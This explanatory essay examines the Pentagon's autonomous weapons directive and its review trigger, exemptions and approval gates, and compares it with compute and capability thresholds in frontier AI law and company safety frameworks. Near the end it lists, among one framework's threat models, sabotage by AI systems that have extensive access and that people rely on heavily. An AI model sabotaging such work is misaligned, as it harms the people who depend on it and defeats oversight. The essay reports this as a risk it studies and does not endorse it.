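# The Pentagon's autonomous weapons review as a model for capability-triggered review of frontier AI

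## What the Pentagon's autonomy review is and why it is compared with AI rules

Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, is the US Department of Defense's policy on weapons that can choose and attack targets by themselves. The Pentagon issued it in November 2012, when no other country had a public policy on the subject, and reissued it in January 2023. Its central provision is a review gate, a point that a project may not pass until named reviewers approve it. Three top officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding (entry into operational use).

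The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Under the directive, semi-autonomous weapons are meant to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Most of today's precision-guided weapons are semi-autonomous.

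The Pentagon's review matters outside the military because regulators of advanced AI also have to decide which systems should get a special review. Senior reviewers don't have time to examine every system, and regulators can't simply select the riskiest ones when nobody can yet measure the risk.

### Three kinds of trigger

A trigger is the fact about a system that makes a review compulsory. It can be an assessed risk, as when a doctor refers a patient to a cardiologist because a risk score based on age, blood pressure and cholesterol has passed a set figure. It can be the quantity of an input. For example, a fire code might require an inspection of any workshop that stores more than a set amount of petrol, without anyone having to estimate the chance of a fire. Or it can be a function, as when a town inspects every kitchen that cooks for the public, however clean it is.

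A trigger based on assessed risk directly addresses what people care about, but it needs data. A quantity is easy to check but only loosely related to danger, since a careless workshop with one can of petrol may be more dangerous than a careful one with fifty. A function is usually known early, from the design, and any disputes are then about what counts as that function.

Directive 3000.09 has a functional trigger, meaning that whether a weapon needs the three approvals depends on its autonomy rather than its test results. An autonomous drone needs them however well it tests, unless its intended use is exempt. A semi-autonomous missile has to pass the ordinary tests but does not need the approvals, even if its record is mediocre.

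The review criteria still reflect a judgment about risk. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that autonomous defences for bases and ships, along with non-lethal systems, are exempt from the extra review because existing checks are enough to keep them safe. Officials made this judgment once, for whole classes of weapon, when they set the criteria, so nobody has to repeat it for each new system to know whether a review is due.

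### The military's risk matrix

The US military also has a method that starts from assessed risk. The Department of Defense's system safety standard, *MIL-STD-882E*, defines risk as a combination of a mishap's severity and probability. Engineers list a system's hazards, give each one a severity category and a probability level, and look up the risk level in a table.

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
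|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

"Catastrophic" covers any mishap that could cause a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage, or a financial loss of at least $10 million. "Negligible" means at worst an injury that causes no lost workdays, minimal environmental impact, and a financial loss under $100,000. Engineers then try to reduce each risk, and an official with the proper authority must formally accept any remaining risk.

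If a lethal weapon might attack the wrong people, the severity of that hazard is "catastrophic", because a single death is enough to qualify. The risk level then depends on the hazard's probability. It is High if engineers expect the hazard to occur sometime in the life of the weapon, Serious if it is unlikely but possible, and Medium if it is improbable, which the standard generally defines as less than one in a million.

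That row is very hard to pick for new software. Under the standard, engineers should preferably use real data on how often a hazard occurs, but a new system has no such history. They fall back on the verbal descriptions, so "remote" or "improbable" becomes a matter of opinion. Testing can replace opinion only with a very large number of trials. If the one-in-a-million figure is a rate per engagement, a tester who wanted 95% confidence from trials alone would need about three million engagements in a row without a failure. The trials would also have to resemble a real battle, with an enemy trying to fool the sensors, and a substantial change to the software would put the old results in doubt.

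The standard has a separate classification for software, the software control category, which grades a software function partly by its degree of autonomy. So even a risk-based assessment depends partly on what the software has authority to do.

The Pentagon uses both approaches. The directive requires developers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to follow MIL-STD-882E, and the senior reviewers consider whether the design minimises the probability and consequences of failures. These weapons therefore undergo risk assessment, but that assessment does not determine which of them go to the three officials.

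### From 2012 to 2023

Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, signed the first version of the Department of Defense's directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), on 21 November 2012. Its stated purpose was to minimise "the probability and consequences of failures" that could lead to unintended engagements. According to the definition quoted in Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013), an unintended engagement is a use of force that causes "damage to persons or objects that human operators did not intend" as targets. The directive also addressed the loss of control to unauthorised parties. If a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform lost its communications link, it must not start selecting targets that no authorised person had chosen. The 2023 reissue dropped the sentence containing this rule.

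Paul Scharre led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive, and his other work explains why one weapon's mistake might deserve the attention of three senior officials. Gizmodo quotes his warning that an autonomous weapon could keep attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition. If other weapons of the same type share the flaw, many could fail at once. In a set of slides, Scharre (2018) called this the "runaway gun" and listed precedents including the Patriot air-defence missiles that hit friendly aircraft in 2003 and the flash crashes of automated stock trading. The slides came six years after the directive, so they are better evidence of how he thinks than of what the group discussed in 2012.

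A shared flaw is also hard to assess with the risk matrix. Mechanical parts tend to wear out one at a time, and engineers can use past breakdowns to predict roughly how the fleet will fare. But a thousand copies of the same program may work perfectly for years and then all make the same mistake on the same day.

The directive changed little in its first decade. Change 1, dated 8 May 2017, was administrative and updated office titles and references. A year later the Pentagon split the office of one of the three approving officials, the under secretary for acquisition, technology and logistics, into two new posts. The directive continued to list the old post as an approver until 2023.

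Pentagon rules require officials to review each directive every ten years and then cancel, extend or revise it. Horowitz gives this requirement as one reason the autonomous weapons directive was reissued in 2023. His other reasons are advances in AI, widespread misunderstanding of the 2012 text, and the war in Ukraine, where jamming of radio links had shown how useful weapons are if they can work without those links.

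The document grew from 15 pages to 24 without major new limits on autonomous weapons, Breaking Defense reported. In a detailed reading of the new text, *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023) found the essence of the review largely unchanged. In his opinion, the most significant clarification was a definition of "specific target group", the phrase that distinguishes semi-autonomous from autonomous weapons. It covers a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a particular model of tank. He also noted that the standard for testing and training had softened from the 2012 requirement to "ensure" that weapons function as anticipated to a requirement to "provide sufficient confidence" that they will.

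Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a June 2026 presidential memorandum that ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days. "The directive", without a year, means the January 2023 text.

### Two common misreadings

The directive restricted neither the development nor the use of autonomous weapons, though many people believe it bans them. Human Rights Watch called the 2012 version "the world's first moratorium on lethal fully autonomous weapons". *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons* (Kahn, 2023) traces that description to confusion about the directive's ten-year lifespan, which all Pentagon directives share. Some leaders inside the department made a similar mistake and treated the review as a bureaucratic barrier that nobody was meant to pass.

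Horowitz says categorically that the directive prohibits no type of autonomous weapon and does not regulate research, prototyping or experiments. Scharre, however, reads a new paragraph of the 2023 text as ruling out weapons with no limits in time and geography. That is a real constraint, but it applies to how a weapon must work, so a developer can meet it and continue.

The other mistake is to think the policy requires a human "in the loop" to approve each attack. Senior officers have made this mistake in public. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who oversaw requirements at the Pentagon's counter-drone office, said that under existing policy "you have to have a human within the decision cycle at some point". Gregory Allen quotes him in CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, along with a four-star general who said much the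 same, and replies that the colonel "is simply wrong". The error mattered because Pelini's office developed defences against drones, and the policy expressly exempted that kind of autonomy from the senior review.

What the directive does require is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Horowitz, who says that his office left out the "loop" wording on purpose, illustrates the difference with the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that has defended Navy ships since 1980. A sailor normally controls it. When more missiles are coming in than a person can track, the sailor switches it to automatic and it fires without asking. Nobody approves the single shots, and yet a commander has authorised the system and an operator has decided that this is the moment for it. (Nuclear weapons are a separate matter: the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review does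 promise a human "in the loop" for them.)

These errors matter for anyone who wants to copy the directive. Horowitz complains that imaginary barriers become real ones because developers who expect a prohibition don't submit their weapons for review. In C4ISRNET's *When should the Pentagon update its rules on autonomous weapons* (2019), Scharre points out that the directive sets out a process for reviewing weapons but leaves the overarching policy question open. Evidently, a review process can deter developers much as a ban would, even if no reviewer has ever rejected anything.

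### Why frontier AI needs a trigger too

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A company trains one model, and customers then use it to write software, draft contracts or answer questions about chemistry. The risk matrix is even harder to fill in for these models than for a weapon. With a missile, at least the severity of harm is known. With a general-purpose model, severity is as uncertain as likelihood, because the worst outcome depends on what the model turns out to be able to do and on who uses it.

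Regulators cannot give every chatbot and spam filter a special review, so they need a trigger. The main candidates are compute thresholds, based on how much computation was used to train a model, and capability thresholds, based on what testers find the trained model can do. A compute threshold works like the petrol rule. A capability threshold is closer to the directive's approach, although the directive goes largely by what a weapon's designers intend it to do.

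In February 2026 the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic fell out over, among other things, the use of Anthropic's model Claude in fully autonomous weapons, and the directive's definitions became part of the dispute. According to Just Security, it is unclear where AI agents that plan operations and propose courses of action to commanders would fall under those definitions. The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities or to systems that are not weapons, so it is not a ready-made rule for AI models. Horowitz recommends it as a model for other countries' military policies, but applying it to civilian AI would go beyond that recommendation.

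The step is tempting because a functional trigger can be used before anyone has measured the risk. Whether it would work well for AI depends on three problems already evident in the Pentagon's experience.

A developer who wants to avoid a review can game the trigger by building or describing a product so that it falls just outside it. Just Security reports that some weapons are semi-autonomous only because of military doctrine and policy, although their hardware can do more, and that contractors use whatever terms win contracts. Anduril, which makes the Altius drone, has said that an operator makes the final decision on each attack. That may be sincere restraint, but outsiders can't distinguish it from relabelling.

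The senior review's rare use is harder to interpret, because the requirement may have discouraged bad projects or good ones, or there may have been nothing to review. Allen wrote in 2022 that no Pentagon organisation had tried to get a weapon through it. After the Pentagon reissued its directive, DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) found the department unwilling to discuss the subject.

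The last problem is that the directive sets no acceptance criteria, which are testable conditions that a system must meet, such as a maximum error rate in a specified test. Reviewers have to verify "appropriate" human judgment and that failures have been reduced to "acceptable levels", but the directive gives no figure for either. The trigger determines which systems must be reviewed, and the reviewers have to decide what is good enough to pass.

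## How a weapon goes through the senior review

### Which text is in force

The Pentagon may already have replaced the January 2023 directive. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered an update in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He gave the Secretary of War 90 days, which ran out on 3 September, and told him to review the directive every year after that. (The Secretary of War is the Secretary of Defense. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the department uses "Department of War" as a second name under an executive order of September 2025.)

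The memorandum sets aims for updating the directive but doesn't supply new wording. The update has to account for the rapid progress of AI, respect the chain of command and fit the administration's general policy on military AI. That policy could support quite different revisions. Officials could cite its passage on "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" to argue for shortening the senior review, or its requirement for reliable, controllable systems and rigorous testing to argue for keeping it.

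A week later, US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a hasty update could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths if it weakened the reviews. He called the January 2023 text the Pentagon's core policy on autonomous weapons. Just Security still described the update as pending on 24 July. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, a House committee had approved a bill telling the Pentagon to update the directive, but it was uncertain whether a more specific Senate draft would pass.

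It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the September deadline. By law it must brief the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*), but the briefing need not be public. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), published on 2 December, does not mention a new directive, but the article is about plans for a new drone warfare headquarters, so the omission is weak evidence. The steps below come from the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), and a later version could change any of them.

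### What the directive leaves out

Some weapons are excluded from the directive and so do not need the senior review, though other Pentagon rules may apply to them. Others are exempt from the three approvals but must still meet the directive's requirements on testing, training and human judgment.

The directive does not apply to:

- cyber capabilities
- unarmed platforms, with or without a crew
- unguided munitions
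- munitions that an operator guides by hand, for example with a laser or a wire
- mines
- unexploded ordnance
- autonomous systems that are not weapons

Several of these exclusions follow from the idea of autonomy. An unguided bomb doesn't select a target, and a soldier steering a wire-guided missile has already chosen one. Scharre notes that the 2023 text refers to "armed platforms" where the 2012 text had "platforms". The change makes clear that the policy doesn't cover unarmed surveillance drones, even if they fly themselves.

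The exclusion of mines and cyber capabilities is harder to explain in this way. A mine may explode under a vehicle years after it was laid, without anyone choosing that vehicle as the target. Malicious software might spread through a network and select which computers to disable. On a plain reading, both come close to selecting and engaging a target without further human intervention. The directive gives no reason for leaving them out, but it can't simply be that they lack the function that triggers the review.

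The last exclusion raises the question of what counts as a weapon system. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating targeting software as a weapon system in its own right, because it now combines sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike. Under the 2023 text, a developer could argue that such software only advises people and is therefore not a weapon.

### What makes a weapon autonomous

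If the directive applies, the next question is whether the weapon is autonomous, meaning that it can "select and engage" targets on its own. Selecting means identifying an individual target, or a specific group of targets, for attack. Flying to the area, avoiding obstacles and keeping formation with other drones do not count as selecting a target, even if software does all of them.

A weapon can also automate much of the attack itself without counting as autonomous. A semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, choose when to fire and home in on the target. The operator only has to keep control of the decision about what to attack. Just Security gives the example of Operation Spiderweb, a Ukrainian attack on Russian airfields in June 2025. Operators picked the final target groups on their screens.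 The drones could then adjust their flight path after losing the radio signal, prioritise targets with onboard cameras and detonate on impact. As described, they would probably be semi-autonomous under the American definitions.

A homing missile that locks on after launch is a borderline case. A pilot chooses a target beyond the range of the missile's sensor and fires. The missile flies to the right area, switches on its sensor and locks on to what it finds there, which might not be the chosen target. The directive still classes the missile as semi-autonomous if the pilot's procedures "maximize the probability" that only the chosen targets are in the sensor's view when it switches on. This is the only mention of probability in the definitions that separate semi-autonomous from autonomous weapons, and the directive gives no figure for it.

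The operator can also select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, and let the weapon choose which tank in the formation to hit. But the operator may not simply tell the weapon to look for tanks.

Just Security describes a case that the definition does not settle. Reconnaissance aircraft spot a formation of tanks, and 20 minutes later a brigade launches a swarm of drones at it. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks that seem to have belonged to the formation, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group the commander selected.

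An operator-supervised weapon selects and engages targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The directive counts such a weapon as autonomous, not semi-autonomous. The Phalanx gun, for example, is autonomous whenever a sailor has switched it to automatic, even if the sailor is watching closely.

### The four exempt uses

The directive includes a flow chart for working out whether a weapon needs the senior review. It begins with a weapon, or a modification of one, that somebody proposes to develop or field. The questions amount to these:

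- Is the weapon only for semi-autonomous use, or does an earlier senior approval already cover it?
- Is it an operator-supervised system that attacks materiel to defend crewed platforms or staffed installations against time-critical or saturation attacks?
- Is it an operator-supervised system that attacks materiel to defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels?
- Does it use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel?

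A single "yes" sends the weapon into the ordinary acquisition process. If every answer is "no", it needs the senior review.

The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons applies only if the weapon has no mode in which its designers intend it to work autonomously, a condition that Scharre identifies as new in 2023. Many systems have several modes. The Navy's Aegis combat system and the Army's Patriot missile defences, for example, can run with more or less human involvement. A weapon with one autonomous mode needs the review unless another exemption covers that mode.

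A weapon defending a crewed platform or staffed installation is exempt from the senior review only if it meets several conditions. An operator must be able to stop it "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", including when it malfunctions. Its targets must be materiel, the military's word for equipment. The defense must be local, against an attack that leaves little time to respond or involves more incoming weapons than people could handle one by one. People can still get hurt, because Scharre's examples of materiel include aircraft and vehicles, which often have people inside.

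Pentagon officials widened this exemption in 2023. Under the 2012 text, the weapon had to be in the same place as the people it defended. Scharre explains that this gave those people physical control over it, so they could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. The 2023 text allows networked defence, in which a launcher some distance away protects a base.

The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles and vessels was new in 2023. Before then, the Navy would have needed senior approval to put a supervised autonomous weapon on a robotic ship to protect it. Scharre noticed that the wording is oddly looser for uncrewed vessels than for crewed ships, because the uncrewed exemption doesn't require the weapon to be intercepting a time-critical or saturation attack.

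The remaining exemption is for non-lethal force that does not work by physical impact, such as radio jamming against the electronics of a drone.

When a weapon is exempt from the review, programme staff should document that decision before formal development and again before fielding. The 2023 text makes the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment responsible for adding this step to the Pentagon's acquisition guidance. Scharre compares this to creating a box to check. Under the 2012 text, the acquisition process didn't require anyone to check whether a weapon needed the review, so one that did could have passed through unnoticed.

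Commanders also need specific approval to use or modify an exempt weapon in a way that falls outside the exempt uses. For example, an exemption for a ship's defensive missiles would not cover letting them hunt for trucks on shore by themselves.

### The two gates

A weapon that needs the review has to pass two gates. The one for formal development comes after early research. For a major programme, formal development begins at Milestone B, the decision to move from maturing the technology to engineering the product. For other programmes, it begins after the preliminary design review that ends the technology phase. At this point the reviewers have a design and plans to judge, and perhaps some prototypes.

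The second review comes before fielding. Testing, exercises and experiments do not count as fielding, but a prototype does count once troops can use it in operations, so the Pentagon can't avoid the review by calling a weapon experimental while using it in a war. A weapon that the Pentagon both develops and fields has to go through both reviews. The wording suggests that a weapon bought ready-made would need only the second.

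Three officials decide whether a weapon can proceed, once before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest-ranking officer in the US military, take part both times. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering at the first review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment at the second. The weapon also needs the other approvals required of any weapon. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need.

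A military service that wants approval sends its request to the under secretary for policy, marked for the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, which Horowitz used to run. The 2012 version of the directive didn't make clear where a service should start.

The reviewers must verify seven points at each gate. Arranged by subject, they compare as follows.

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
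|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows commanders and operators to exercise it | The weapon, its controls, doctrine and training have demonstrably allowed them to exercise it, and to act lawfully |
| Limits on an engagement | The weapon will keep to the intended time and area, or else stop or ask the operator | No separate point |
| People and objects that are not targets | The design and the planned use account for the risks to them | No separate point |
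| Failures | The design minimises their probability and consequences | Safety and security measures are in place, and someone is monitoring for changes that could cause failures |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy countermeasures | The tests assess performance in realistic conditions and have shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
| Operators | No separate point | They have adequate training, and the controls are easy to understand |
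| AI, if the weapon uses it | Plans exist to follow the Pentagon's AI principles | The use of AI will be consistent with those principles |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

Before formal development, the reviewers mostly judge plans because much of the weapon does not exist yet, but design changes are still inexpensive. Before fielding, they can look at test results, but by then the Pentagon has spent most of the development money, and a refusal would be far more expensive.

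The stated purpose of the quick reprogramming requirement is to let engineers correct unintended behaviour found during operations. The drafters evidently expected testing to miss some faults. The monitoring requirement makes sense for the same reason, since a tested weapon could still fail if its surroundings, input data or use changed.

The list for the fielding review does not separately require evidence that the weapon stays within its limits of time and area, or that its planned use accounts for bystanders, although both were promised at the design stage. Reviewers are unlikely to ignore either subject, because the directive's general testing rules cover the limits and the legal review should cover the danger to civilians.

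Under the AI principles, military AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October report by a congressional watchdog, which found that the Pentagon does not consistently follow its own AI guidelines. The report covered the Pentagon's AI weapons and projects in general, so it does not show that any weapon passed the senior review in breach of the principles, but it suggests that reviewers have reason to check compliance carefully.

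Human Rights Watch (2023) wrote that the new directive showed the department was serious about having policies and processes for these weapons, but called it an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

### The working group

The 2023 text created an Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group to support the three senior officials, who cannot read every test report themselves. The under secretary for policy appoints its chair. The other members come from the offices of the under secretaries for research and acquisition, the General Counsel, the chief digital and AI office, the office that oversees operational testing, and several parts of the Joint Staff. All members must be federal employees or serving members of the military, which excludes contractors and independent experts.

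During a review, the group helps the three officials consider "the full range of relevant DoD interests", but it does not approve weapons itself. A lawyer, a tester and a military planner may see different problems in the same weapon, and the group gathers those problems before the officials decide.

Before the senior review begins, a military service can also ask the group whether a weapon needs it and what problems might come up if it does. This helps developers when the definitions are ambiguous. But the directive does not require services to refer every borderline weapon to the group, so a programme office that is confident in its reading of the rules can document an exemption without consulting it.

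### One munition in four versions

A hypothetical small flying munition carries a camera and a warhead. In its basic version, an operator sees an enemy vehicle on the video feed and selects it. The munition follows the vehicle and dives on it, even if the radio link fails on the way. It is a semi-autonomous weapon because a person chose the target. If it has no autonomous mode, it is exempt from the senior review, although the military service must still test it and train the operators.

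The engineers then change the software so that the operator draws a box on a map and enters a model of tank. The munition searches the box for half an hour and attacks any tank of that model. The operator has chosen an area and a type of target, but a type isn't a "specific target group". The munition itself selects which tank to destroy, so it is an autonomous weapon. Since it attacks with lethal force and isn't defending anything, no exemption applies, and it needs approval before formal development and again before fielding.

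This sort of weapon isn't new. Israel's Harpy drone, which dates from the early 1990s, can find and destroy enemy radars by itself, and Just Security describes it as arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition.

In another version, the engineers turn the munition into an interceptor and mount it on a crewed warship. When a salvo of missiles approaches, the system picks out the missiles and launches interceptors at them, while a sailor watches and can stop it. The system is autonomous, since nobody chooses the individual missiles. It is still exempt from the senior review because an operator supervises it, it attacks materiel, and it defends a crewed ship against a saturation attack.

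The ship's interceptor is exempt only because it meets every condition. It would need the senior review if the sailor had no way to intervene or if it also attacked people in the water. On an uncrewed ship, the same interceptor would be exempt under the 2023 text but would have needed approval under the 2012 text.

The last case is a software update that the manufacturer offers for the basic munition, the one whose operator selects a vehicle on the screen. The update lets the munition search for tanks by itself if the operator switches on a new mode. The camera, warhead and airframe stay the same, and operators might use the new mode once in a hundred flights, or never. The updated munition still needs the senior review, because the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons does not cover one with an intended autonomous mode. Under the directive, an autonomous modification of a non-autonomous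 weapon also counts as a new case, so the munition's earlier record does not exempt it.

### The judgments about risk inside the exemptions

Classifying these weapons did not require estimating their probability of harm. Only the searching munition would need the three approvals, even if in tests it hit the wrong vehicle once in 5,000 attacks and the basic munition did so once in 50.

The trigger depends on a weapon's circumstances as well as its function. The ship's interceptor selects and engages targets by itself, but it does not go to the three officials. Compared with the searching munition, its circumstances make a mistake less likely or less serious, or make autonomy more worth having.

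The drafters built the kinds of consideration that a risk assessor would weigh into the exemptions. Limiting a weapon to defence narrows the situations it is used in, which makes targets easier to identify. Something flying fast towards a warship during an attack is probably a missile, while a vehicle in a field could belong to anyone. Supervision gives a person the chance to stop a malfunction. A rule against targeting people removes some of the worst errors, and non-lethal force makes most errors less harmful. The words "time-critical" and "saturation" concern the benefit of autonomy. Against a salvo of missiles, the crew may lose the ship if a person has to decide on each shot.

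The 2023 changes are good evidence for this reading. A supervised gun that selects and fires at incoming targets to defend an uncrewed ship needed senior approval in 2022 and does not need it now. The gun's function did not change, so the officials who rewrote the directive must have changed their minds about whether that use deserved the attention of three senior people. They may have decided that it was safe enough, or that uncrewed ships had become important enough to justify the risk.

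The trigger is arguably still functional, only with more conditions, because defending a ship and having an off switch are also facts about what a weapon is designed to do. That fairly describes how staff apply most of the conditions. They look at the target, the place and the type of force, and they don't need statistics. Supervision is less clear-cut, because a weapon counts as operator-supervised only if it is designed so that a person can stop it before the damage becomes unacceptable. Someone has to judge how fast the weapon could do harm, how fast a tired operator could react, and how much damage is too much. This amounts to a small risk assessment, made before anyone knows whether a senior review is due.

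A judgment about a whole class of weapon can also be wrong about some of its members. The Patriot system, whose missiles hit friendly aircraft in 2003, is a defensive weapon that attacks materiel under human supervision, so a battery guarding a staffed base would probably qualify for an exemption today. Scharre lists that accident among his precedents for the "runaway gun", but the directive leaves weapons of this kind to the ordinary process. That may be reasonable for missile defences that the military can test using decades of experience. But the exemption does not require such experience, and a new supervised interceptor with untried software would qualify just as easily.

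## Compute and capability thresholds in frontier AI policy

Pentagon staff can usually classify a munition from its design, because the designers decide whether it will pick its own targets. The designers of a language model decide its size and training data, but discover much of what it can do only after training. Anyone who wants to single out certain models therefore needs a trigger other than design. Legislators in the European Union, California and New York chose the amount of computation used in training, while the leading AI companies, in their own safety frameworks, mostly chose what the trained model can do.

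### Estimating training compute

A language model learns from text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it predicts the next token better. The usual estimate of the arithmetic involved is:

total FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the number of operations per parameter for each token. To make a prediction, the computer multiplies each parameter by some value and adds the result to a running sum, which takes two operations. Working backwards from the error in the prediction takes about four more, two to pass the error back through the model and two to work out how the parameter should change.

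For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the estimate is:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

A training run of 3.6 × 10^25 operations would use about as much compute as Meta used to train the largest version of Llama 3.1, released in 2024. That is above the European threshold of 10^25 and a little over a third of the 10^26 threshold that California and New York use.

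An auditor can check the compute figure against the hardware. If 16,000 chips each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, together they perform 6.4 × 10^18 per second, and the training run takes about 65 days. The developer's records should show roughly that number of chips in use for that length of time.

Newer training methods complicate this calculation. Many models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count toward the total. A trillion-parameter model that uses 40 billion parameters at a time would need 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train on the same 15 trillion tokens, a tenth of the total for the model in the example, which is less than half its size. Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from its graded attempts, adds computation that the formula leaves out, because the model has to generate the attempts before it can learn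 from them.

### What happens above the line

The EU AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model meets the legal test if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 51 presumes that a model meets this test if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that the model will cross it.

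A developer can try to rebut the presumption by arguing that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk despite its training compute. The Commission decides whether to accept the argument. It can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, for example because of its benchmark results or number of users. European law therefore uses compute as a proxy for capability, and evidence about the model can override it in either direction.

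California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has no such procedure. It defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. The law covers a developer once the developer starts a training run that it intends to take past that threshold. Most of the duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act originally differed substantially, but amendments in 2026 brought it close to California's law.

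| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 10^25 FLOP, rebuttable | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
| Status in December 2026 | Duties apply since August 2025, and fines are possible since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Main duties | Test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, secure it against theft and attack | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model | Publish a safety framework and file information with a new state office |
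| Time to report a serious incident | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Highest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

None of these laws requires a developer to get official approval before releasing a model. A developer that crosses a compute threshold must test, publish and report, whereas a weapon that meets the Pentagon's trigger must pass a review before it can proceed. New York came closest to a stronger rule when its legislature passed a bill in June 2025 that would have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed that provision.

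The threshold of 10^26 operations comes from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers of models above it to tell the federal government about their training plans, security measures and safety tests. The order set a threshold a thousand times lower, at 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, evidently on the view that a small model could be dangerous if it had the right speciality. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

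### The argument over compute

Compute is the only one of these facts that a developer knows before the model exists. The developer has to book and budget for chips months ahead, so it can calculate then whether a model will cross a threshold. That leaves time to prepare tests and security before there is a model to steal or misuse. The compute figure is also hard to dispute, since two engineers with the same records should get nearly the same answer. Because more compute has generally produced more capable models, a high threshold covers the developers most likely to build something new and dangerous, but not universities and small companies.

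The computation needed for a given ability keeps falling, which is a problem for compute thresholds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a threefold improvement in algorithmic efficiency over a year as an example of ordinary progress. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today could be matched with about 3.3 × 10^25 next year and 1.1 × 10^25 the year after. In a little over two years, a developer could match a model at California's threshold while staying below Europe's.

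In terms of the petrol rule, it is as if petrol became three times as flammable every year while the fire code stayed the same. This is a reason to lower the compute threshold. But developers are also using more computation each year, so a fixed threshold catches more and more models, which is a reason to raise it. The Commission can change the European threshold without a new act of parliament, and a California state agency must recommend updates every year from 2027. Both still have to choose between missing efficient models and catching ordinary ones.

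This objection seems decisive against using compute to measure danger, but much weaker against using it to decide which models to examine. An early signal that is easy to obtain can be useful even if it is wrong about many models, provided that a better test follows. A law that imposed heavy burdens based on compute alone would be harder to defend.

### One safety framework, step by step

Anthropic's policy is a good example of a capability-based framework, partly because the company has published its revisions and partly because it recently said it had met one of the thresholds. On 2 December, Anthropic still listed version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, as current.

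**Threat model.** The policy begins with the ways in which a model might contribute to a catastrophe, and it names four:

- helping people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons
- replacing the rare experts needed to develop new ones
- sabotage by AI systems that have extensive access and that people rely on heavily
- automating research and development (R&D) in fields where sudden progress could upset international security

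For the last of these, Anthropic's tests focus on AI research itself, since faster AI research could bring on all the other dangers sooner.

Each threat has a threshold. For known weapons, a model meets the threshold if it could "significantly help" someone with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage.

Anthropic can meet its threshold for automated R&D in two ways. One is to have models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and twice the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend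 must look likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

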